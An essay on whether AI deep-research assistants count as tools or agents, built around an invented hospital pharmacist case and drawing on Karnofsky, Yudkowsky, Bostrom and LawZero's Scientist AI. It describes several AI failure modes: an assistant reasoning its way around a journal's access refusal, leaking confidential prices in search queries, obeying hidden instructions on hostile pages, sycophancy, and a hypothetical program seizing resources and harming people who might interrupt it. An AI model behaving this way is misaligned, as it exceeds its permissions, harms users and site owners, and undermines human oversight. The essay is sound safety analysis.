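# Does an AI research assistant stay a tool because humans act on its reports?

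## What an AI research assistant does between the question and the report

An AI research assistant takes a question in ordinary language, gathers information on it for minutes or hours, and writes a report for the person who asked. It uses a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text) connected to a search engine and a page reader. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one, usually called "deep research" or "research". Some people consider such a system a tool, like a map, because a person reads the report and decides what to do about it. Others object that the system does a good deal before there is any report to read.

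Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to decide which of two blood thinners, A or B, the hospital will stock. Both prevent clots and can cause bleeding, and the budget covers only one as the routine choice. She types the question into a research assistant and goes back to her other work. Developers have questions like hers in mind. The sample task in OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* calls for clinical outcomes, cost-effectiveness and regional prices in a single cited analysis. Everything about A and B in the run that follows is invented.

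### From the plan to the report

The run usually starts with a plan. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the system may ask a few clarifying questions and then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before searching begins. The pharmacist's plan has five headings: clot prevention, bleeding, patients with weak kidneys, the availability of an antidote, and price. She adds a sixth, supply shortages, and approves it. Some runs skip this stage. In Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a version for software developers, plan review is off by default, so the system goes straight from the question to the search. Even with a review, the pharmacist has approved only headings, because the system has not yet written its search queries.

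The first queries are plain, such as "A versus B major bleeding trial". The search engine returns titles and extracts, and the system opens the promising pages and searches the long ones for the passages it needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* lists running a search, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. The system can also write and run small programs, for example to convert prices from two countries into one currency.

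Then two sources conflict. A large trial found fewer serious bleeds with A, while a later study of hospital records found no difference between the drugs. The system responds with queries it could not have planned at the start, about whether the patients in the records study were older and whether their doctors prescribed a lower dose. The results suggest that most of those patients were over eighty and that many had weak kidneys. The pharmacist's hospital treats many patients like that, so one of the plan's six headings has become the main issue, and the next several queries are all about kidneys.

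The search loop is this repeated cycle of choosing a query, reading the result and using it to choose the next step. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes searches that build on each other while the system is "determining exactly what to investigate next". Without the loop, a program could run a fixed list of queries using the same search engine and just as many requests, but the records study would have had no effect on anything that came after it.

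Next the system tries to open the full text of the records study, but the journal's server denies access because the paper is only for subscribers. The ordinary options are to look for a free copy in a public archive, use the abstract, or state in the report that the full text was unavailable. There are less ordinary options too, and the pharmacist's question does not rule them in or out. She asked about blood thinners and did not think about what the system should do if it couldn't open a paper. She will not know that it was denied access unless she is watching the progress display. In this run the system uses only the abstract.

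The question also doesn't determine when the assistant should stop searching. Google lets its system decide how much to search and read, within a hard time limit. In this example, the last few searches have turned up only papers the assistant has already read, so it begins to write.

The report recommends A as the routine choice, with a small stock of B for a specified group of patients, and links each claim to a source. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT also gives the user a list of the sources used and a history of how it did the research. The pharmacist can check the links or read the history. She can also ignore the report and order B, and the hospital's stock doesn't change until she places an order.

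### How long a run takes and how many searches it makes

The most exact figures from late 2026 come from Google. Its standard research system makes about 80 searches for a typical question. The more thorough version, Deep Research Max, makes up to about 160 on jobs such as a full survey of a company's competitors. Most runs should finish within 20 minutes, and none may exceed 60. A typical run costs an estimated one to three dollars. These are Google's own estimates for customers who build the system into their software. They may well hold roughly for ordinary users too, since Google's *Deep Research Max* announcement says the Gemini app and Google Search use the same research infrastructure, but Google gives no separate figures for them.

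Other developers give less precise figures. The OpenAI guide, which covers two older models, mentions "tens of minutes" and hundreds of sources. OpenAI's *Search and deep research* puts deep research at several minutes or more and an ordinary search at a few seconds. Anthropic promises answers "in minutes" but gives no number of searches. Exame's *Deep research para executivos* (2026), a survey of four products for business readers, reports dozens of searches per run and waits of a few minutes to half an hour. Perplexity was the quickest, claiming at launch to finish most jobs in two to four minutes.

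Google's typical figure of eighty searches in twenty minutes works out to one every fifteen seconds, not counting the pages the system opens in between. A pharmacist who wanted to approve each query would have to sit at the screen for the whole run and answer four times a minute, so she might as well do the searching herself. In practice, users approve either a plan or nothing, and the system picks the individual steps.

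Users have some control over the loop as it runs. In ChatGPT they can interrupt it, change its focus, or restrict it to websites they name. Software developers who use OpenAI's models can cap how many calls the system makes in total to its search engine and other services, but the cap may not always hold. In November 2025 a developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, of setting the cap to 5 and often seeing more than 100 completed searches. This is weak evidence because it is one person's account of one older model, but it concerns the setting that OpenAI recommends as the main way to limit cost and delay.

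### The report and the requests

A research assistant affects the world in two ways. It sends the user a report, and it sends requests to other computers. In the pharmacist's case, those computers belong to a search company, some drug regulators, a public archive and the journal that denied access to the page. In the record of a run that OpenAI returns to developers, the final message is one entry in a list, and the searches, page openings, pieces of code and calls to outside services are separate entries. The pharmacist normally reads only the final message.

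Most of the requests are only to read something, which is usually harmless. But a query also sends text to somebody else's machine, and the machine's owner can keep it. Suppose the pharmacist has uploaded the confidential prices that her hospital pays, and the system puts one of them into a query to see whether other hospitals pay less. The system has then disclosed that price outside the hospital, even if the report never mentions it. Google advises caution when combining private documents with web access in this way. It also warns that a malicious page or file may contain text written to manipulate the system that reads it. A drug company's page could in principle hold a hidden instruction to favour B.

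Other requests would change something outside the assistant, for example by sending an email, submitting a form or editing a shared file. Whether an assistant can make such requests depends largely on its developers. According to OpenAI, when a user connects an app such as Google Drive to ChatGPT, deep research uses the app's functions for reading but not those for writing. Google lets users connect outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other software, and what a request can do depends on the service.

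OpenAI's restriction is a limit on requests, and nobody could infer it from the fact that the product ends in a report. A second system, with permission to write to the hospital's ordering software, could place an order for A halfway through its run and then deliver the same report as the first, word for word, so a reader with only the two reports could not tell the systems apart.

### Tool, agent and oracle

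AI companies use "tool" and "agent" in their own senses, which causes confusion here. Google calls its research product an agent, and Anthropic describes its system as operating "agentically". In this sense, an agent is roughly a language model that works through many steps and chooses them as it goes, which any system with a search loop does. Developers also call the search engine and code runner that the model uses "tools". The argument about research assistants began with different definitions of both words, so neither usage settles it.

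Those come from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two programs that share their first step. Each calculates which action, A, would do most to raise some quantity, P, given a set of data, D. They differ in what comes next:

- A tool displays the result. It summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, its likely consequences and the other options that scored well.
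- An agent executes action A.

In the pharmacist's case, P might be the number of patients who avoid both clots and serious bleeds for each pound spent, and D the studies and price lists. A tool would show her the comparison, while an agent would order the drug, even if both did the same calculation. So the distinction doesn't depend on how capable a system is, and a product sold as an agent can still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition.

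An oracle is an AI system, possibly with goals of its own, that people confine to answering questions. From the outside it looks like a tool, since a question goes in and an answer comes out. Karnofsky distinguished the two by whether the system has goals. He conceived of a tool as having none, whereas the oracles in the discussions he had read had goals of their own. The makers of such an oracle had it "trapped in a box" and had to worry whether its answers served those goals.

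Karnofsky had not always distinguished tools from oracles. A year earlier, in the exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he called the system he was proposing a form of oracle. His correspondent, the programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, passed on a classification from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. This scheme classifies systems by the job they do, so the pharmacist's assistant is an oracle however it works internally. Applying Karnofsky's later terms requires someone to inspect those internal workings.

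### Where the dispute came from

This argument is more than a decade older than AI research assistants. In May and June 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, which Tallinn supported and Karnofsky was evaluating. Karnofsky asked why a machine that could predict the results of different actions should not simply report them. Tallinn answered that calculating the answer would itself have to be safe. In May 2012, Karnofsky published an essay on LessWrong arguing that a system which displays its conclusions is far safer than one which acts on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had posted a reply by September. According to LessWrong's entry on tool AI, he listed several ways in which such a system would raise similar problems of specification and safety.

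None of them was discussing a product that anyone could use. The program Karnofsky sketched for Tallinn in 2011 worked on a fixed body of data and sent out only its printed result. The pharmacist's assistant started with a question and had to find its data. By the time she opened the report, the assistant had sent about eighty searches, and more requests for pages, to computers that neither she nor the hospital owns, and it had chosen nearly all of them without her. She alone decides which drug to stock. Is that enough to make the system a tool, or do the requests it sent matter too?

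## The case that an assistant which only reports is a tool

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings to get another, or ignore the map. People who think the pharmacist's decision is enough to make her research assistant a tool see the assistant the same way. It compares drugs instead of routes, and she places the order herself, as the driver drives the car.

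### Calculating an action and carrying it out

The case starts from an argument in Holden Karnofsky's 2012 essay, which the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints in part. He argued that most programs calculate the best action and execute it in separate steps, so programmers can keep the calculation and replace the execution with a display. He thought nearly all the software of the time either worked this way or easily could. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson acted as an agent on the show, answering by itself, but it could instead have shown a person its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

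He had sketched the calculation a year earlier, in a few lines of code that appear in Karnofsky and Tallinn. The program starts with a fixed list of possible actions and a fixed body of data. It predicts the outcome of each action, scores that outcome by what the user asked for, and reports the action with the highest score. The pharmacist's list would be short: stock A, stock B, or stock one with a small reserve of the other.

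A program like this finds a maximum by comparing numbers, but it doesn't pursue one, because it takes no step to improve any patient's outcome. Karnofsky concluded that describing it as "wanting" something is a category error. He expected mistakes, such as misreading the question and ranking the wrong drug first, but saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery.

He was less sure how far the separation would extend to much more capable systems. He thought intelligence involves considering several actions and scoring them before taking any, but said he was not highly confident of this. He also accepted that some routes to general AI, such as copying a human mind without understanding how it works, might rule out a tool mode.

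### The argument in five steps

Karnofsky did not number his premises, and he had no research assistant to apply them to. Applied to one, the argument goes like this:

1. The only thing the assistant delivers is a report.
2. A report changes nothing of consequence until someone acts on it.
3. The reader can check the report, use it or discard it.
4. So every change of consequence passes through a human decision.
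5. A system of which this is true is a tool.

The argument does not depend on the assistant being careful or well informed, because the hospital comes to no harm as long as the pharmacist notices the mistake. If she throws the report away, she has lost twenty minutes and a few dollars. If the system had ordered five hundred boxes of A overnight, she would have learned of the mistake only when they were delivered. A pharmacist is well qualified to assess a comparison of two blood thinners, though Yudkowsky doubted that a user could follow the explanation of a sufficiently complicated plan.

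A "tool" in the sense of step 5 can still be dangerous. Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a very powerful program of this type would be dangerous with a malicious user, because it would help that user get whatever he wanted. Karnofsky claimed that the danger would then come from the person, and that people would have to guard against it as they guard against danger from other people.

### Whose doing is the order?

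Premise 2, that a report changes nothing until someone acts on it, is hard to dispute if it is only about timing. But people often take the argument to mean also that the order is the pharmacist's doing and not the assistant's. That further claim needs some support, since the report recommended A and she might have chosen B without it.

The best support comes from law. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré considered cases in which one person creates a situation and a second person exploits it to do harm, without the two acting together. They wrote that if the second person's act is "free, deliberate, and informed", it normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. Lawyers call the second person's act a new intervening act and say it breaks the chain of causation.

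The English Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) sets out the principle and quotes a passage from the legal scholar Glanville Williams that could almost be about research reports. Williams wrote that giving someone reasons to do something, urging him to do it and telling him he will benefit may make the act much more likely, but do not cause it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. The House of Lords had relied on the same principle in 2007, in the case of a man who supplied a drug to someone who took it and died. It held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug himself.

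These rules are about people and crime, but Hart and Honoré did not think the principle applied only in courts. As Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that judges take their causal distinctions from ordinary life. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for the importance they gave to human choice. So it seems fair to apply the principle here, provided we keep its conditions.

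The most important condition is "informed", because the law makes exceptions for deception and mistake. In the pharmacist's run, the assistant could open only the abstract of the hospital-records study. If the report states this, she knows how much she can rely on the study, and her choice is informed. If the report cites the study as though the system had read all of it, she is choosing under a mistake, and the principle gives much weaker support to the claim that the result is hers alone. Premise 2 therefore relies on premise 3, that the reader can check what she has been given.

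English law has not settled how much a person must know. In the Field case, a jury convicted a man of murder after he gave another man whisky, intending him to die. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that the hidden intention had changed the nature of what the victim was doing. In 2026 different judges of the same court disagreed, because the victim knew he was drinking whisky and they saw no evidence that deception had led him to drink it. They found the conviction unsafe, for this and other reasons, and certified the point for the Supreme Court. Applied to research assistants, the later reasoning suggests that an accurate report leaves the choice with the pharmacist even if the system had a hidden aim in writing it, while under the earlier reasoning that aim could matter in itself.

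Some lawyers reject the principle altogether. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, points out that courts have often held the first person responsible despite a deliberate act by someone else. In one case, the victim of an attack deliberately refused a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons, and her attacker was still held responsible for her death. The article prefers an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg that the more expectable an act is, the less it breaks the chain of causation, even if the act is voluntary. If nearly every pharmacist who gets such a report orders what it recommends, the report would be among the causes of those orders under Feinberg's test. Experiments would be needed to find out how often readers follow such reports.

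Even Williams thought that human choices have causes, and he said that people can study them like anything else. He meant his principle for deciding who is responsible. Under it, the pharmacist answers to the hospital for the order, but the principle doesn't help predict how many hospitals will switch to A after a thousand pharmacists read similar reports. Karnofsky, however, was concerned with safety more than with blame, and for safety the modest claim about timing, that a person can say no before the stock changes, may be most of what the argument needs.

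### The answer about collecting data

The pharmacist has no such moment before the searches. Karnofsky had heard a version of this objection, which was that a tool may have to collect data before it can score the options, and that collecting data is an action, possibly a dangerous one. He answered in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* that a tool takes its existing data as fixed. Programmers might also approve in advance a few simple, safe ways for it to get more, such as querying Google. These approved actions make up the permitted set. For anything else, the program would explain what further data it suggests collecting, and why and how, and people would decide whether to collect it.

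He expected the small permitted set to grow. People could experiment with giving the program more autonomy, one field at a time, and drop a particular step of human review once it was clear that the step worked as intended.

A hospital could run a research assistant this way. The pharmacist would load a folder of trials and price lists, and the system would compare the drugs. It might report that the ranking of drugs A and B depends on patients with weak kidneys, whom the folder barely covers, and suggest searching a public archive. The pharmacist would approve the search or do it herself, then run the comparison again. After fifty such suggestions had needed no correction, the hospital might let the system search that archive without asking, but would still review any suggestion to write to a manufacturer.

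Her actual assistant does very little of this. Its data were never fixed. It does have a permitted set of a sort, because its developers decide which types of action it can take, and a defender can fairly add that web search was Karnofsky's own example of a safe action. But approving a type of action leaves its content open. Permission to search covers a query about a published trial as well as one that contains the hospital's confidential price. Karnofsky also seems to have had simple lookups in mind. A run of eighty searches, most of them chosen in light of earlier results, is harder to assess in advance than any one of them.

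AI research assistants now rarely suggest further data to a person before looking for it. When the trial and the records study conflicted, Karnofsky's tool would have reported the conflict and proposed a way to find out more, but the assistant ran the next search without asking. A proposal would have let the pharmacist refuse the requests. Instead, she can only read about them in the run's history after they have gone out.

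She also had no part in extending the system's autonomy. It came with its permissions already set, and the same product, with the same permissions, will survey a company's competitors. Karnofsky imagined people earning that confidence separately in each field. Skipping this makes commercial sense, because hardly anyone would pay for an assistant that stopped eighty times to ask. That explains why the product departs from his design, but it doesn't show that his reasons for calling the design safe still apply.

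Karnofsky set such programs apart in 2011. Tallinn had suggested that it is hard to define a class of AI systems without goals, since even a system that answers questions might be maximising the probability that its answer is true. Karnofsky replied that he had heard this argument repeatedly and that it had never made sense to him, at least outside the context of a program designed to rewrite its own code "and/or collect its own data". He made this remark in passing in an email, and did not say that such programs were dangerous. But a research assistant does collect its own data, so his confidence about the Google Maps design does not automatically extend to it.

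### From the only deliverable to the only effect

The five-step argument has a gap. Premise 1 is that the assistant delivers only a report. The conclusion in step 4, that every change of consequence passes through a human decision, requires the stronger premise that the report is the assistant's only effect. An assistant can deliver only a report to its user and still have effects elsewhere, including on computers the user doesn't know about.

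The difference hardly matters for the program Karnofsky sketched for Tallinn, because it never has to fetch any data. Tallinn still worried about side effects, meaning changes in the world caused by producing the answer rather than by a reader acting on it. He thought a powerful enough system might seize resources to complete its calculation. Karnofsky answered that a computer comparing actions must be able to estimate an action's consequences without performing it, as people do when they think ahead. He could not see where such a calculation would interfere with the world.

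Whatever its merits against Tallinn, this answer is about predicting, whereas an assistant that uses a search engine must send it a query before getting any results. The pharmacist can check, use or discard only the report. If the query discloses the hospital's confidential price, the disclosure has happened before she opens the report, and she can't undo it by throwing the report away.

The argument can be repaired by adding the premise that every request the assistant makes while preparing the report is either harmless or approved by a person. Step 4 then follows again, at least if approving a type of request in advance counts as deciding on it. But the repaired argument depends on which requests are permitted and whether the system makes only those. OpenAI's read-only rule for connected apps is the right sort of evidence here.

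### Two reasons for calling a system a tool

The argument so far has been about who acts. Karnofsky also called Google Maps a tool for a different reason, that it wants nothing. People often treat action and goals as if they always came together. LessWrong's entry *Tool AI*, for example, contrasts a tool with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior".

Whether a system acts without a human decision is a separate question from whether it has goals. A hospital's stock system might reorder a drug whenever fewer than twenty boxes remain. No person decides on each order, yet it would be odd to say that the system wants the shelf to be full. An oracle, which only answers questions, could have goals of its own. People decide how to act on its answers, but it may choose those answers for their effect on those people.

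The oracle example shows why the absence of goals matters even to someone who relies on human decisions. The pharmacist is supposed to be the safeguard, but she learns about A and B largely from the report. If the system only makes mistakes, she has a reasonable chance of finding them, because errors tend to leave inconsistencies and broken references. A system trying to get her to order A could select true facts and sound references that all favored A, and checking the links would then reassure her without revealing the bias.

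### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build an AI system that has no goals is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Like other work, including Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the proposal rejects the picture of advanced AI as a single goal-driven mind. Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain a body of data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues intend it as a tool for scientists and as a check on the actions that AI agents propose.

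LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio leads this work, has since developed the design in more detail. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three properties that a system can have to different degrees: affordances, the actions open to it; goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others; and intelligence. The design aims for high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. In these terms, the claim that people act on a tool's output is about its affordances, and the claim that it has no goals is about its goal-directedness.

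The designers want to keep goals out of the system in two ways, starting with the training data. People write with purposes, so a model that learns to imitate their text may pick up those purposes along with the facts. LawZero's remedy, called contextualisation, is to rewrite the data to record who said what. If a manufacturer claims in a brochure that drug A causes fewer bleeds than drug B, the rewritten data would record that the manufacturer made this claim, and that record would be accurate even if the claim were false. The system would still have to estimate from all the evidence whether A really causes fewer bleeds.

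The other measure, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is that training never uses information about what happened after somebody relied on a prediction. If users preferred answers in favour of A, ordinary training on user ratings would make such answers more frequent. Scientist AI's training would not use them, so the system would have no way to learn that favouring A gets better ratings.

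*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a mathematical argument. Given a statement y and a context x, the paper's predictor returns a number, Q(y | x). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to y after starting from certain initial probabilities and learning from the whole data set. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its answers.

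Bengio and colleagues then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the kind of serious harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger across many questions in a coordinated way. Such predictors should be very rare among all possible predictors, and nothing in the training would steer towards them. The result depends on those assumptions, which for now concern a system still under construction. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished method for it. They also exclude honest mistakes due to missing data and deliberate misuse by people.

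Scientist AI is the modern form of Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no wants, but its designers do not share the view that an answer is harmless until somebody acts on it. Forecasts can change what they forecast. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of an election prediction that influences the result. Voters still act between the prediction and the result, but no single voter decides whether the prediction should sway the election. The same could happen with blood thinners. If hundreds of hospitals read that blood thinner A is in good supply and all switch to it, it may run short, even though each pharmacist made a sensible decision.

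For this reason the 2026 design treats releasing an answer as an action that needs a safety check. Before releasing a prediction, the system estimates the odds of a specified harm if it answers and if it stays silent. If answering would raise the odds by more than a set amount, it withholds the prediction. During training, LawZero also plans to ask how likely an event would be if the system gave one answer or another, so that the system has no reason to pick the answer that makes itself come true. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is still an open problem.

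None of this shows that the pharmacist's present assistant has no goals. Its language model learned from human text, and developers commonly train such models further on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio and colleagues suspect that both practices produce goals nobody specified. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they would like to hear, as a present-day example. This is a reason to doubt that research assistants in general lack goals, but it is far from proof that any one of them has a goal of its own. Still, someone who calls her assistant a tool because it has no goals would need evidence about how its developers trained it, and the report she receives doesn't contain any.

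Scientist AI also does less than the pharmacist's assistant. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, it runs no experiments and has no drive to settle an uncertainty by intervening in the world. When two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over both. The pharmacist's assistant looked for the reason the large trial and the records study disagreed, whereas Scientist AI would have returned a probability that allowed for both.

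## The reply that choosing what to look up is already pursuing a goal

When the large trial and the records study disagreed, the pharmacist's assistant searched for the reason, and when it couldn't get the full text from the journal's server, it used the abstract. Both steps were meant to answer a question about two drugs. Pursuing a goal means choosing steps for the result they should bring about and changing them when they fail, which is what the assistant did. A critic can object that it had been pursuing a goal for twenty minutes before the pharmacist had anything to decide, and that something that pursues goals is not a tool.

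### The work behind an answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection before Karnofsky's essay, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He had often heard people propose building a superintelligent machine that only answers questions and therefore needs no goals. He replied that it would need goals "in order to decide how to think". The machine has to plan how to acquire knowledge, pick out what matters in the data it receives, and find one answer among all the possible responses. Very few of the possible arrangements of a computer's memory would do any of this well, so something has to steer the machine towards one of them. A goal of answering questions then leads to subgoals, such as getting the information it needs.

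Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at her watch and tells a colleague it is 7:30 doesn't feel that she is pursuing a goal. But she wanted to answer, and she could do so only because she had bought a watch and learned as a child to turn her head.

He was writing about a machine that also rewrites its own code, which the pharmacist's assistant doesn't do during her run. His point about acquiring knowledge applies more directly, since the assistant uses its search loop to plan what to learn next.

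Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky's passage was vague. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that it ignored his comparison with ordinary software, which calculates a great deal and still works as a tool. He also pointed out that one could fit a utility function, a score that ranks outcomes, to the behaviour of Google Maps or anything else. So being able to describe a program as maximising something proves little.

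He is right about that, but a search loop does more than fit a description of pursuing a goal. We can describe a stone rolling downhill as heading for the valley, but a wall will stop it. When the assistant was refused, it found another way to get the same result.

### Plans that nobody intended

Nick Bostrom gave a reason to worry about this kind of goal pursuit in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Programmers who don't know how to solve a problem can specify what would count as a solution and have a program search for one. A powerful enough search may find a solution that meets the specification in a way they never intended. Bostrom noted that such a solution can do harm even when the machine only reports it, because people may carry it out without seeing what is wrong with it.

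The search itself can also go wrong. A sophisticated program has to plan its own work, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It will favour plans that make a solution likely within the time limit. Bostrom imagined a very capable program finding a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating any people who might interrupt it. The program would carry out this plan to find its answer, so nobody could read the plan and reject it first.

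His examples came from much simpler programs. In one experiment, an evolutionary search, which varies designs and keeps the ones that score best, had to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, a component engineers normally consider indispensable. The researchers first concluded that the winning circuit should not work. They then discovered that it was using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby personal computers, which it amplified. Nobody would say that program had ambitions. The researchers had specified an oscillating output but not where the oscillation should come from. Similarly, the pharmacist asked for an answer without specifying what to do about a source that denies access.

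Bostrom considered the search programs of 2014 far too weak to find a plan for taking over the world, and said that for practical purposes they worked like tools. Getting around a journal's paywall takes much less ability than finding such a plan. He also suggested that building an agent on purpose might be better than letting goal pursuit emerge by accident from a powerful search, because people would then know where to find the agent's values and could inspect them.

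### What a fact is worth

Some simple decision theory shows why a system might get round a refusal without any ambition at all. Suppose that, partway through the run, the evidence gives A a probability of 0.6 of being the better drug for this hospital. A report that recommends the better drug scores 1, and a report that recommends the worse one scores 0. If the assistant wrote its report now, it would recommend A and could expect a score of 0.6. But it could consult another source first:

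- An open database points to the better drug 90% of the time. If the assistant recommends whichever drug the database favours, it can expect a score of 0.9.
- The article that the journal's server refused to send points to the better drug 99% of the time, which gives an expected score of 0.99.

The value of information is how much learning something first improves the expected result of a decision. Here the database is worth 0.3 and the article 0.39. If the two sources take the same effort to read, the article scores higher unless the system's scoring subtracts more than 0.09 for getting past the refusal. A system that picks the highest-scoring option will then try to get the article, even if it has no hostility to the journal and no interest in which drug the hospital buys.

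A source is worth nothing if it couldn't change the report. A database that was right only 55% of the time would be useless here, because A would remain the better choice even if the database favoured B. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test based on this idea, in which an AI agent has to make a plan from incomplete records and can question someone who holds the missing facts. The value of each hidden fact is how much worse the plan may turn out if the fact stays unknown. A program computes this value, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The test also includes control cases in which the hidden fact makes no difference to the plan. A good agent asks only about the few facts that would change its decision.

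The value of the refused article also changes during the run. Suppose the assistant consults the open database first, and the two sources make their mistakes independently. If the database favours A, the probability that A is better rises to about 0.93, and the article can add only about 0.06. If the database favours B, the evidence conflicts, the probability that B is better is about 0.86, and the article can add about 0.13. With a penalty of 0.09 for getting past the refusal, the same system would respect the refusal when the database favoured A and get past it when the database favoured B. Someone who had watched it behave well in an easy case could well be wrong about how it would behave in a harder one.

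Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, give the general rule, which they trace to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. For each available look-up e, the system calculates

E[V(I_e)] − c(e)

and chooses the look-up for which this is highest. I_e is the evidence it would have after the look-up, V is the expected value of the decision it would then make, and c(e) is the cost. Because nobody knows beforehand what a look-up will reveal, E averages over the possible results. Deciding at once is also an option, with a cost of zero, so the rule covers when to stop as well as what to read.

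Liu and colleagues call such look-ups epistemic actions, a term from cognitive science for actions that improve the basis of a later choice. In their example, turning one face of a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube round only shows the solver another side. Someone defending the tool position might say that a research assistant only ever turns the cube round. But the assistant's look-ups happen on other people's computers, and some epistemic actions do change things. If the assistant emailed the maker of A to ask about a possible shortage, the maker might alter its production. Liu and colleagues point out that questioning a person or another AI system can change the behaviour that the question was meant to reveal.

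### What training on correct answers rewards

The figure of 0.09 is meaningful only if the system has a scoring like the one in the example. Training could supply one. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) describes a simple academic version, in which a language model can answer a factual question from memory or retrieve some text first. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. Retrieval multiplies the reward by a number between 0 and 1, to account for the time and money it uses. The best policy is to retrieve whenever the chance of answering correctly afterwards, multiplied by that number, is at least as high as the chance of answering correctly from memory. Training by reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more common.

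Suppose a developer trained a research assistant with only this kind of reward. One run gets the correct answer from the open database, and another gets it in the same number of steps by ignoring the journal's refusal. Both get the same reward, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct and how many steps the search took. It also wouldn't fall if a query disclosed the hospital's confidential price. This doesn't matter in the experiments, because the task contains no refusals or secrets.

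A developer who wants the system to respect refusals could add a penalty for getting past them, but the penalty has to be large enough. If the grader detects only one in ten violations, the penalty must exceed 0.9, almost the full value of a correct report, for the expected penalty to exceed 0.09. Even that may not be enough in every case. Without the open database, getting the article would raise the expected score from 0.6 to 0.99, so an expected penalty of 0.1 or even 0.3 would not deter the system.

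This is a reason to keep some actions out of the calculation altogether. Liu and colleagues mention that privacy and safety may be constraints rather than costs. If a rule removes getting past the refusal from the options, the article's accuracy makes no difference.

But we can't infer the system's goal directly from its reward. Training on correct answers makes some habits more frequent, and which ones depends on the situations that came up in training. If no training question involved a refusal that the system could get around, training didn't teach it whether to do so. The system may also follow a fixed routine where, according to the theory, it would weigh whether a step is worth taking. For example, according to Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT's deep research always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches.

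Experiments also suggest that language models are not very good at this weighing. Ding and colleagues found that models failed to choose optimally even in simple tasks, whether they were only given instructions or also trained with reinforcement learning. This was partly because the models misjudged their own knowledge. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, until a statistical correction reduced it to 0.029. But when the task was to find a prize in one of several boxes and the probabilities were supplied, even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could do the reasoning needed to follow the best policy.

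*When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) gave two small models, including the same Qwen model, a budget to spend on sources at different prices. They often stopped after buying a little useful evidence, as the theory recommends. But changing the budget showed that they had difficulty judging when they had enough. Commercial research assistants use much larger models, which may well judge better. As these assistants improve, the calculation about the refused article should predict their behavior better, unless their developers change the scoring or the options.

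### Route planners and chess programs

If pursuing a goal were enough to make something a worrying kind of agent, a lot of familiar software would qualify. A route planner finds a new route when the driver misses a turn. A chess program evaluates thousands of moves, chooses one that should lead to a win, and changes its plan when the opponent replies. Karnofsky's list of tools included Rybka, a strong chess program.

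The chess program is a good test because it pursues its goal well enough to beat nearly everyone who plays against it. It is still harmless because it can consider only legal moves. Distracting the opponent or bribing the referee might also improve its chances of winning, but neither is among the moves it compares.

A defender can say that the pharmacist's assistant pursues a good answer in the same way. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to doubt this. It accepts that a tool works well for finding a route between towns, but argues that an agent is much more useful for complex plans, including some that involve research and experiments. A route planner already has its map when the driver asks for directions, while a research assistant has to collect its information from other people's computers, and nobody has listed its permitted actions the way the rules of chess list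 the legal moves.

### Scope, duration and means

Goals differ in their scope (which results count), their duration (how long the system pursues them) and the means allowed. A thin goal concerns a single answer or a similarly limited result, and the system stops pursuing it once it gets that result. A lasting goal concerns the state of the world and continues from one task to the next. The last row of the table describes an imaginary system for comparison.

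| System | Scope | Duration | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | A good route to one destination | Until the driver arrives | Calculations on map and traffic data |
| Chess program | Winning one game | Until the game ends | Legal moves |
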